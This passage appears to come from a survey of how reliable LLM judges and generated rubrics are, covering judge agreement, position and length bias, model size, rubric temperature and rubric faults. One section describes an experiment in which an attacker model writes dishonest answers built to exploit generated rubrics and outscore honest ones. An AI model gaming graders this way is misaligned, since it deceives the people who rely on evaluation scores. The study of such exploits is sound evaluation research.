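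|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.715 | 0.878 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.372 | 0.868 | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.325 | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.289 | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 0.892 | 25.3% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha of any judge in the repeated runs, 0.979 on JudgeBench and 0.992 on MT-Bench. Its alpha on JudgeBench was almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, but its kappa was about a third as high.

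Position bias may help make a judge repeatable. If a judge strongly favours the first answer, few of its verdicts are close enough for rounding to flip. The study did not test this explanation, but it would explain how a judge can give very stable verdicts when the order is fixed, yet often change them when the answers are swapped.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026) also found in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* that small judges can be more consistent than large ones. They ran twelve judges five times at temperature zero on 534 items, most of them chatbot answers that a judge had to check for problems such as harmful advice or malicious code. Every judge gave the same verdicts at least 95.5% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest that a smaller network leaves less room for outputs to vary. GPT-4o's variation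 could also come from changing batches on OpenAI's servers, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Small judges are not steadier in every experiment. Llama 3.1 8B was unusually inconsistent in the temperature experiment by Li, Sleem and colleagues .

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with human raters. GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and so did both judges, using a rubric that described each 20-point range. Each judge scored every answer three times.

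| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores on every measure. Both judges were too generous. Subtracting a constant from their scores could partly correct this, but it would leave the low correlations unchanged. The correlations also varied greatly by subject. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.506 for Qwen and 0.026 for Llama, while on factual questions it was 0.678 for Qwen and 0.592 for Llama. These figures are less certain than the overall ones because each subject had only 60 answers.

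The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with the human scores. Both judges therefore responded to something in the answers that people didn't count as quality. Agreement between these two small judges would have been misleading evidence that either was right.

Disagreement among the nine human raters does not explain the low correlations, because their average pairwise correlation was 0.967, which is remarkably high for ratings of free text. Answers from such a weak model may have been easy for people to grade, so these judges might do better or worse on more typical material. Tiwari tested no large judge on the same answers, so we can't tell from this study how much of the problem is due to size.

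### Position and length

Larger and more accurate judges tend to have less position bias, but there is little evidence that size alone reduces it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B changed its preferred answer on 32.0% of the LLMBar pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the four MiniMax judges. These models differ in developer and training as well as size, so the difference can't be attributed to parameter count. Among the MiniMax judges, the newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, changed its preferred answer most often.

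Across the study's eight main judges, accuracy on LLMBar and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that changes its preferred answer when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. Qwen3-1.7B's flip rate of 32.0% therefore limited its accuracy over both orders to at most 84%, but its actual accuracy was only 46.3%. Most of its errors must have come from choosing the same wrong answer in both orders, which averaging over the two orders would not correct.

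Judges can show more position bias on harder items. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of the MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. A slight lean towards the first answer decides the verdict only when the judge finds little else to separate the two, which happens more often when it cannot work out the correct solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of JudgeBench, and their flip rates were lower there than on MT-Bench, falling from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini.

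Norman and colleagues also calculated a position-bias score on MT-Bench, the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that ignores position should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 0.002.

A low bias score can be misleading, because flips towards the first answer cancel out flips towards the second. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.013 although it flipped on 13.7% of pairs. Ties may also distort the score. Without ties, the score could never exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, slightly above its full flip rate of 0.189. The flip rate is easier to interpret, and it also shows that Qwen 3 8B has a serious bias.

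Studies disagree about how much answer length affects judges' verdicts because they measure the effect differently. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *When the Judge Changes* added the same harmless padding to answers and measured how much this affected the verdicts. The resulting bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

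Both studies included MiniMax M2.7, which had a correlation of 0.0004 in one and a padding score of about 0.13 in the other. These results are compatible because length varies along with other qualities in ordinary answers, and the effects can cancel out across a whole benchmark. Padding adds length but nothing useful, so it better tests whether someone could raise a score by writing more.

### Help for small judges

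Writing a more detailed prompt is an easy way to try to improve a judge, but small judges often can't use the added detail. Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 general-purpose models, including open models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and gave them five types of prompt. The basic prompt stated the task and asked for a verdict with an explanation. Others added detailed criteria or guided the judge through a chain of reasoning.

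The researchers first removed almost all models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, because these returned their verdict in the required format less than 90% of the time. They then removed models with low F1 scores, setting the minimum at 0.85 for small models and 0.90 for large ones. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer that remained. Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x7B, which has 46.7 billion parameters, also failed despite their size.

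The twelve remaining judges were then tested with the three best prompts. Qwen2.5 14B and the open models with at least 32 billion parameters scored highest with the more complex prompts, especially the chain-of-reasoning prompt. Most of the other smaller open models did better with the basic prompt or the detailed criteria. GPT-4o had the best result overall, an F1 score of 0.96 with the chain-of-reasoning prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not benefit from the complex prompts, and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash outperformed it.

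Long prompts also caused formatting errors. Open models of up to 32 billion parameters returned a readable verdict in only 74% to 85% of cases when they used the chain of reasoning to judge attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An evaluator who discards unreadable verdicts may therefore measure accuracy on the easier items.

Asking a judge to review its own first verdict made its results worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B dropped the most, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1. A judge that misunderstood the answer the first time often has no new information to help it correct the mistake.

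The researchers also read the explanations behind the verdicts. They rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B as high quality, but only 80% to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the 7B model's explanations were too general, and others did not match the verdict. Reading a small judge's explanations may therefore mislead people about why it gave a score.

One person labelled all 534 items in this study, so the F1 scores partly reflect how closely each judge matched that person's reading of the task. The models are also old for late 2026. A current model with 8 billion parameters may handle a detailed prompt that a 2024 model of the same size could not, so the 14B and 32B marks are best treated as a reason to test prompts on the actual judge.

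Pairing a small judge with a stronger one can raise its accuracy, but the pair may do no better than the stronger judge alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had two judges debate each LLMBar pair for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached an accuracy of 0.897, up 0.243 from the first round. GLM-5.1 scored 0.900 without any debate, so an evaluator who can afford it may as well use it alone. Some of the rise may also come from repairing unreadable verdicts, because the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. The researchers did not keep the logs needed to find out how often this happened.

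### Size, generation and training

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their commercial models, but they often sell a larger and a smaller model of the same generation. Norman and colleagues tested five such pairs. The larger model's figure comes first in each cell.

| Larger and smaller model | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 0.451, 0.396 | 0.309, 0.325 | 0.045, 0.047 |
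| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.451, 0.432 | 0.487, 0.466 | 0.053, 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.457, 0.376 | 0.606, 0.372 | 0.083, 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.447, 0.437 | 0.603, 0.578 | 0.002, 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.489, 0.484 | 0.875, 0.782 | 0.004, 0.015 |

The larger model agreed better with the labels in nine of the ten comparisons. Many of these gaps are small, and on the 350 JudgeBench items a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance. The gaps for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench are much larger. Position bias shows no such pattern, since the larger model had the lower bias score in three pairs and the higher score in two.

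JudgeBench scores rose more consistently with newer model generations than with larger model size. OpenAI's main models went from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.466, well ahead of the older and larger GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, the same three main models had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, so an evaluator using only that benchmark would have seen almost no improvement in two years.

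Parameter count is an equally poor guide to agreement across model families. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same kappa on JudgeBench, 0.289 and 0.283, although Llama is nearly nine times as large. Price can also be a poor guide. GPT-oss 120B and GPT-4o-mini both cost $0.15 per million input tokens at the time, but their kappas were 0.687 and 0.325.

However, a newer version is not always a better judge. *When the Judge Changes* compared four MiniMax releases and found no significant change from one to the next, even before correcting for multiple tests. The largest difference between neighbouring releases was 0.022. These were small updates within one series, whereas about two years separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4.

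Training a small model specifically to judge can partly make up for its size if the task is close to its training. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned 1.7B judge matched an unmodified 8B judge on one of their datasets. When Biskupski and Kleber gave specialised models unfamiliar criteria, all of them did worse on average than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B. The specialised models were Prometheus 2, which was trained to score text, and several models trained to detect harmful content. One of the harm detectors, Granite 3 Guardian, still beat Qwen in four of the six categories that matched its training.

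### Reasoning effort and recent models

Reasoning effort complicates comparisons of size, because a smaller model that reasons at length may use more computation than a larger one that answers immediately. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or limited it wherever the provider allowed, which made the judges easier to compare but may understate what the same models can do with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still use 128 tokens for thinking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash could use none, so the large difference in their position-bias scores may not come from size alone.

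*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on a much harder judging task. Each of its 92 items contains two proposals for AI safety research, both written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge must pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of the 19 models tested, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

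To produce the labels, ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Filtering the pairs made the labels more dependable, but it also means the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. That figure also rests on simulated comparisons, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals.

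With only 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 scored just above that range, and the other 18 models scored within it. Testing 19 models also makes a high score by luck more likely. If they all had preferences unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, the best would reach 60% in roughly four or five tests out of ten. Fable 5's result alone is therefore weak evidence of skill.

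Fable 5's accuracy rose with reasoning effort, which makes luck a less complete explanation. It went from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when the model scored one proposal at a time. Both results use the same 92 pairs, so the second is only partly independent of the first, and each 12-point rise amounts to 11 pairs. Of the five models tested at several effort levels, only Fable 5 improved in both formats.

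Swapping the order of the proposals still changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to be less accurate. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told them not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Most models did worse without the human raters' rubric.

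A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time for a considered opinion. The people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. More time might make the human labels more consistent, and access to related papers might help the models judge novelty better. The reported 17-point gap could therefore grow or shrink in a more realistic test.

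## Sampled rubrics with fixed scoring

When language models both write and apply a rubric, the two steps have separate temperature settings. One design samples the rubric, usually once, and then scores every response against it at a temperature close to zero. Repeated scoring gives almost the same result each time, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change with a different sampled rubric, so the agreement can make the score look more precise than it is.

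The original rubric gave the answer about the sky 0.80. Suppose the same generator, given the same prompt, writes two more rubrics, and the judge always scores a given criterion the same way.

| Rubric draw | Positive criteria (points) | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Air scatters short wavelengths more (5), sunlight contains all visible colours (3), why the sky is not violet (2) | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
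| Second | Air scatters short wavelengths more (5), names Rayleigh scattering (3), why the sky is not violet (2) | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Third | Air scatters short wavelengths more (5), sunlight contains all visible colours (3), uses plain language (2) | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

All three rubrics are reasonable. An evaluator who stores the first one and uses it to score the answer a hundred times will get 0.80 every time and may report a standard deviation of zero.

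### Temperatures in published systems

It is hard to tell how many developers use exactly this design, because papers may report the judge's temperature but not the rubric generator's. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about images, and had Gemini-3-Pro write a rubric of about seven criteria for each of 50,248 training questions. During training, a large Qwen model judged the answers at a temperature of 0.0. The decoding settings list no temperature for Gemini-3-Pro, but the rubrics were sampled if the researchers kept a default above zero.

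In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues did the reverse, with a trained generator that writes the rubric at a temperature of 0.0 and a trained judge that samples its verdict at 0.7. A majority vote over five judge samples raised the 8B version's average accuracy from 70.1% to 73.0%. All five samples use a greedily written rubric, so the vote reduces the judge's random errors but doesn't correct faults in the rubric. To build their training data, they used commercial models and set the temperature to 0.0 for both stages.

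Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, sampled at both stages, with a temperature of 0.7 for open-weight models. They used one set of general criteria for whole benchmarks, whereas the other systems write a rubric for each question or task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, left the judge at OpenAI's default temperature, which is usually 1.0. Liao and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 1.

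| System | What one rubric covers | Generator's temperature | Judge's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | One question about an image | Not listed | 0.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, trained models | One prompt | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, training data | One prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, open-weight models | Whole benchmarks | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gerek and colleagues | One coding task | Not listed | Provider's default |

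None of these systems combines a stated rubric temperature above zero with greedy scoring. But each normally draws only one rubric for whatever the rubric covers, so the effect of that draw on the scores goes unmeasured, whichever temperatures the developers chose.

### Reasons for keeping one rubric

One reason to reuse a rubric is cost. In the coding study, a rubric cost about $0.25 and a judgment about half a cent. At those prices, generating one rubric and scoring 15 solutions against it costs about $0.33, compared with about $3.83 if every solution gets a new rubric. Liu and colleagues also point out that developers can cache a rubric and reuse it to score many responses, which removes the cost of generating it each time.

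A stored rubric also makes scores comparable. When two answers are graded against different rubrics, one may score higher only because its rubric was easier, so Gerek and colleagues compare raw scores only when the solutions share a rubric. People can also read and correct a stored rubric before it is used, which they cannot do if the generator writes a new one for every call.

Low-temperature scoring then removes most of the judge's random variation. This helps in reinforcement learning, where training would otherwise reward some answers for scores that were high by chance.

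Sampling is supposed to add variety, since some sampled rubrics may include useful criteria that the generator's most probable rubric lacks. This variety helps only when someone combines several drafts, because a single sampled rubric is no more varied than a single greedy one. Xie and colleagues pooled criteria from 70 pairs of answers and kept about 60 criteria that overlapped as little as possible. On RewardBench2, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, the selected criteria gave an accuracy of 82.27%, compared with 79.11% for a random selection from the pool.

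### Greedy rubrics

Setting the generator's temperature to zero can hide how much the score depends on the choice of rubric. In the sky example, a greedy generator might always return the first rubric, and the answer would always score 0.80. The evaluator would never see the second and third rubrics, which are just as reasonable but give scores of 0.50 and 1.00.

The greedy rubric may not be typical of the rubrics the generator writes. As in the essay example, a text that starts with the most probable words can end up unlike most sampled texts. The greedy rubric can also change completely when a developer rewords the prompt or updates the model. A developer who compares two prompts with one greedy rubric each can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the particular rubric each one happened to produce.

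Greedy decoding may not return the same rubric twice, because a rubric is a long text with many near-ties between candidate tokens, and rounding can change which token is chosen. Greedy decoding is also unavailable with the newest Anthropic models. Saving the rubric to a file is a better way to reuse it exactly, and it works at any temperature. The evaluator has to generate more rubrics to learn how much the scores depend on which one was sampled.

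### Three rubrics for each coding task

Gerek and colleagues did this in November 2026 and also measured how much the judge itself varied on the same material. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from Python projects. Each task gives a coding agent a problem description and the project's code, and the agent returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A patch resolves the task if it passes all the designated tests. The researchers wanted a way to score patches without running tests, for use on projects that lack suitable ones.

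An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code as it stood before the fix and writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The agent sees neither the reference solution nor the patches under test. It does receive a target number of criteria,

$$N = \min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8 + \frac{L}{12}\right)\right),$$

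where $L$ is the number of lines that the reference solution changed. Most fixes are small, so the median rubric has 10 criteria.

GPT-5.4 then judges a patch in one call. It receives the problem description, the patch and the text of the criteria, but not the weights. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is again 1 for a criterion met and 0 for one not met. There are no negative points, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. With ten criteria of equal weight, each verdict is worth 0.10.

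Gerek and colleagues regard a rubric as a sample from all the requirements that a project maintainer would set. A score can be wrong because the sample is poor, which they call item-sampling error, or because the judge gives a wrong verdict, which they call rating error.

To measure how much each stage varies, they took 100 tasks and chose four patches for each: the reference solution and the patches that had originally scored lowest, in the middle and highest. The agent wrote three independent rubrics per task, and the judge scored every patch five times against each rubric, for 6,000 judgments in all.

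| | Same rubric, repeated judgments | Different rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Rank agreement on the four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

Changing the rubric moved a patch's score about four times as much as repeating the judgment did. The 0.081 is the standard deviation of three averages, one per rubric, each over five judgments. Averaging leaves only about 0.009 of judge noise in each, so almost all of the 0.081 comes from the rubrics.

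Without ties, a tau of 0.96 means two rankings order about 2% of pairs differently, and a tau of 0.74 means about 13%. Four patches form six pairs, so changing the rubric reversed a little under one pair per task on average. The table probably understates the contrast between changing the rubric and rerunning the same one, because the rankings from different rubrics use five judgments per patch, while those from the same rubric use one. The 63 tasks also had to keep the same order in all five runs, while the 33 to 37 only had to match between two rubrics.

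The four patches were also easier to rank than usual, because the researchers had picked them to span the range of scores. When the researchers repeated the comparison on all 1,451 labelled patches that coding agents had submitted for these tasks, with one judgment per rubric, tau fell to between 0.669 and 0.677. Changing the rubric moved a patch's score by 0.11 on average, roughly the value of one criterion.

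The judge in this study ran at provider defaults with reasoning turned off, not at temperature zero. Greedy decoding might have brought the 0.020 closer to zero, but it could not have reduced the 0.081. An evaluator who lowered the temperature would have addressed only the smaller source of variation and might have reported a spread near zero.

The three sets of rubrics were similar in form. They averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per rubric, and divided their weight among the main types of criterion in almost the same proportions. But their specific requirements differed, and this changed the ranking of the patches.

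The judge's scores vary little on average but can still be far off on single patches. One task was to change the default file permissions, and four agents submitted patches whose only effect was that change. Under the same rubric, three of the patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Mid-range scores were also less repeatable than high ones, with an average standard deviation of 0.034 for patches scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0.012 for those above 0.8.

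The judge's scores varied more when it was allowed to reason. At medium reasoning effort, the standard deviation within a rubric rose from 0.020 to 0.030, and the judge wrote about ten times as many tokens. For 107 of the 400 patches, the average score changed by more than 0.10. The study doesn't show which setting was more accurate.

These figures come from one generator, one judge and mostly small fixes to Python code, and 44 of the 100 tasks belong to one project, Sphinx. Another generator could produce rubrics that vary more or less. Comparing three rubrics also shows only how they differ, so it can't reveal a requirement that the generator leaves out every time.

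### Resampled rubrics under attack

In *ImpossibleRubrics* (September 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested whether a rubric can reward a dishonest answer. They wrote 169 test cases, which they call environments. Each contains a question, a small set of documents and a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The question pushes toward a conclusion that the documents cannot support, so an honest answer has to explain why it cannot give one.

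In each test, a generator is given the question and the documents and writes a rubric. An attacker model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest answer from 0 to 100. Another call to Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. The exploit rate is the percentage of environments in which the attack succeeds, so a lower rate is better.

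For example, one question required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that the lack of trials meant zero probability. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents do not allow any estimate, scored 36.

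Across eleven generators, the exploit rate was 8% to 26% on the main set of 150 environments and 36% to 98% on a set of 45 harder ones. The researchers had selected the harder set because attacks had succeeded there against at least two of three reference generators. These results used one rubric per environment. For three generators, Qin and colleagues then sampled more rubrics for the 45 hard environments and ran the attack on each.

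| Generator | New rubrics per environment | Exploit rate, original rubric | Exploit rate, new rubrics (95% interval) | Environments with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63.3% (53.7 to 73.0) | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 81.5% (70.4 to 91.1) | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82.2% (73.3 to 90.4) | 12 of 45 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the attack succeeded against some rubrics and failed against others in 27 of the 45 environments. In those 27, a developer who generated and stored a single rubric would have got a safe or an exploitable one by chance. If it was exploitable, low-temperature scoring would have applied it consistently.

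The counts in the last column are not comparable between generators, because more rubrics give more chances for a mixed result. If every attack had a 90% chance of success, 27% of environments would show mixed results with three rubrics and 47% with six. So the table does not show that Opus 4.8 is less consistent than the other two generators.

Each new rubric also led to a new attack, a new judgment and a new check against the certificate. When the researchers re-tested 22 environments under identical conditions, the result changed for 3 of them. Some of the 27 mixed results may therefore come from these later steps, and the resampling test does not separate their effect from that of the rubric.

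All three exploit rates fell when Qin and colleagues drew new rubrics. Rates of 96% and 98% have little room to rise, so some fall was likely by chance alone. Comparing the generators is more useful. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were statistically indistinguishable, but the 18.1-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 persisted (95% interval 8.5 to 27.8 points).

The absolute exploit rates depend heavily on which model checks answers against the certificate. For one generator, with the same rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 checked the answers, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mixed results across draws are easier to interpret than the absolute rates because the same checker assessed every draw.

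### A rubric pipeline run five times

Xie and colleagues got much steadier results when they repeated their whole procedure with five random seeds. Each run used a different sample of human preferences between pairs of answers and produced a new set of criteria. Two Qwen3 judges then applied each set to four benchmarks of answers with known preferences. The table gives the average accuracy over the five runs and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation in percentage points.

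| Judge | Criteria | RewardBench | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 92.98 ± 0.08 | 75.62 ± 0.15 | 85.71 ± 0.11 | 75.68 ± 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | Generated | 93.75 ± 0.18 | 82.15 ± 0.35 | 88.05 ± 0.22 | 80.72 ± 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.89 ± 0.09 | 74.42 ± 0.18 | 86.85 ± 0.12 | 73.18 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | Generated | 93.42 ± 0.21 | 80.81 ± 0.38 | 88.15 ± 0.25 | 75.65 ± 0.29 |

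The paper summarizes the standard deviation as 0.3 to 0.4 points with generated criteria and 0.1 without, although several of the values with generated criteria are closer to 0.2. Generating new criteria roughly doubled the variation, but it remained far smaller than the gain of about 6.5 points on RewardBench2. The gain on RewardBench was only 0.5 to 0.8 points, but that was still at least two and a half times the standard deviation.

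This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because Xie and colleagues report accuracy over a whole benchmark, not the scores of individual answers. Suppose two sets of criteria each lead the judge to the right answer on 82% of the items. If the 18% that each gets wrong are entirely different items, their verdicts conflict on 36% of the benchmark. The reported deviations would be the same if both sets failed on the same items.

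Two steps in the procedure also make its rubrics more alike. For each pair of answers, the generator checks whether its criteria favor the answer that people preferred, and revises them if they do not. It then merges criteria from many pairs under five broad headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity, which other samples of data are likely to produce too. A rubric drafted once for a single coding task goes through neither step. On three of the four benchmarks, the judge also voted five or ten times per item, which removed some of its own noise.

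Even so, the deviations are surprisingly small. JudgeBench has 350 items, so 0.31 points is about one item. If the criteria affected each item independently, about five items that were equally likely to be judged correctly or incorrectly would produce that much variation. Either the verdicts hardly depended on which set of criteria the judge received, or the gains and losses cancelled out unusually well. Changing the source of the preferences had a larger effect than changing the seed. Qwen3-32B averaged 86.26% over the four benchmarks with criteria drawn from people's ratings and 85.09% with criteria drawn from GPT-4's.

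### Why averages stay stable

Most of the difference between these results comes from averaging. Suppose that each task has its own rubric, and that a new draw is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If the standard deviation between rubrics is $\sigma_R$ for one task, the rubrics contribute

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to the standard deviation of an average over $n$ tasks. With the 0.081 from the coding study, an average over 100 tasks would vary by about 0.008. Each single score would still vary by 0.081.

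Gerek and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked how well the scores separate good patches from bad ones. For each task, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests scores higher than one that failed, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It averaged 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 for the three sets of rubrics over 77 tasks that had both kinds of patch, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

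Each task's AUROC under one set of rubrics was only moderately correlated with its AUROC under another, at 0.58 to 0.74. The study's main results, on 400 tasks, imply that AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.21 across tasks. If the spread is similar across the 77 tasks here, a correlation of 0.66 means that new rubrics typically change a task's AUROC by about 0.18. These changes mostly cancel over 77 tasks, so the average should change by only about 0.02. The observed range of 0.024 is therefore about what we would expect if the sets of rubrics performed quite differently on individual tasks but equally well overall.

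The average also stays high because good and bad patches usually get very different scores. In the main study, patches that passed the tests scored 0.836 on average and those that failed scored 0.513. Changing the rubric typically shifts a score by only a quarter of that gap, so it seldom puts a poor patch above a good one. But it can easily reverse the order of two patches of similar quality, and those are the patches people most often need a score to decide between.

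Qin and colleagues found, on a smaller scale, that the average stayed stable while individual results changed. They drew two further sets of rubrics from GPT-5.6 Sol for 20 of the hard environments. The attack succeeded in 7, 7 and 6 of them across the three draws, but the result changed between draws in 3 of the 20.

Averaging over tasks reduces the error from rubrics only if their errors are independent. A single rubric for a whole benchmark can favour long answers on every item, for example, and adding items does not reduce that bias. The same is true when a generator has the same bias in every rubric it writes.

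It also doesn't help someone who uses the scores one at a time. A developer who accepts any patch above 0.80, or picks the best of several patches for a task, relies on a single rubric for each decision. Comparing coding agents over hundreds of tasks is much safer. Gerek and colleagues ranked fifteen agents by the average score of their failed patches, using one rubric per task, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by tests passed. However, the published 95% intervals account only for the choice of tasks, not for the variation from drawing new rubrics.

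Reinforcement learning falls between these cases. Tian and colleagues sampled twelve answers per question and trained for up to five passes through the data, so one stored rubric could score as many as sixty answers. A rubric that is too strict for all twelve answers does little harm, because the training method compares them only with one another. But a rubric that ranks the wrong answer highest can reward the same mistake on every pass, and scoring at temperature zero makes that error consistent. If these rubrics vary as much as those for the coding tasks, sampling a new rubric would reverse the ranking of about one pair of answers in six.

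Over 50,000 questions, many of these accidents should cancel out in what the model learns. In one comparison, the model scored 68.04 when trained with rubrics and 66.25 when trained only on the correctness of the final answer. The study drew one rubric per question and lists a single training seed, so there is no estimate of how much the 1.8-point gain would change with another set of rubrics.

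## Whether generated rubrics measure the right thing

A generator could write the same rubric every time and still leave out the most important criteria. To detect this, researchers have to compare its rubrics with an outside reference, usually expert-written rubrics or people's preferences between answers.

### Faults in a rubric

The question about the sky can illustrate four common faults.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
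|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | No penalty for claiming that the sky reflects the sea | An answer with this error can keep full marks |
| Criterion that only one kind of correct answer can meet | "Names Rayleigh scattering" | A correct explanation in everyday words loses points |
| Wrong weights | 5 points for plain language, 2 for the scattering of blue light | A clear but wrong answer beats a correct technical one |
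| Vague wording | "Explains the physics adequately" | The judge has to decide what counts as adequate |

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list these four among nine faults. Another is redundancy, where two criteria reward the same thing, so it counts twice. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a similar list to medical benchmarks. That list includes "low signal", where a rubric gives almost the same score to answers of clearly different quality.

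Experts make these mistakes too. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and command-line tasks. For each task, GPT-5.5 simulated five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, criteria with fewer "essential" votes tended to earn more points. However, the panel was simulated and five votes rank criteria only coarsely, so some of these 10 results may be due to panel errors or chance.

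The same study calculated the highest score an answer could get on each rubric while failing one essential criterion. The average was 95% of the total. Long rubrics make such high scores likely even when the weights are sensible, because if twenty criteria are weighted equally, failing one loses only 5%.

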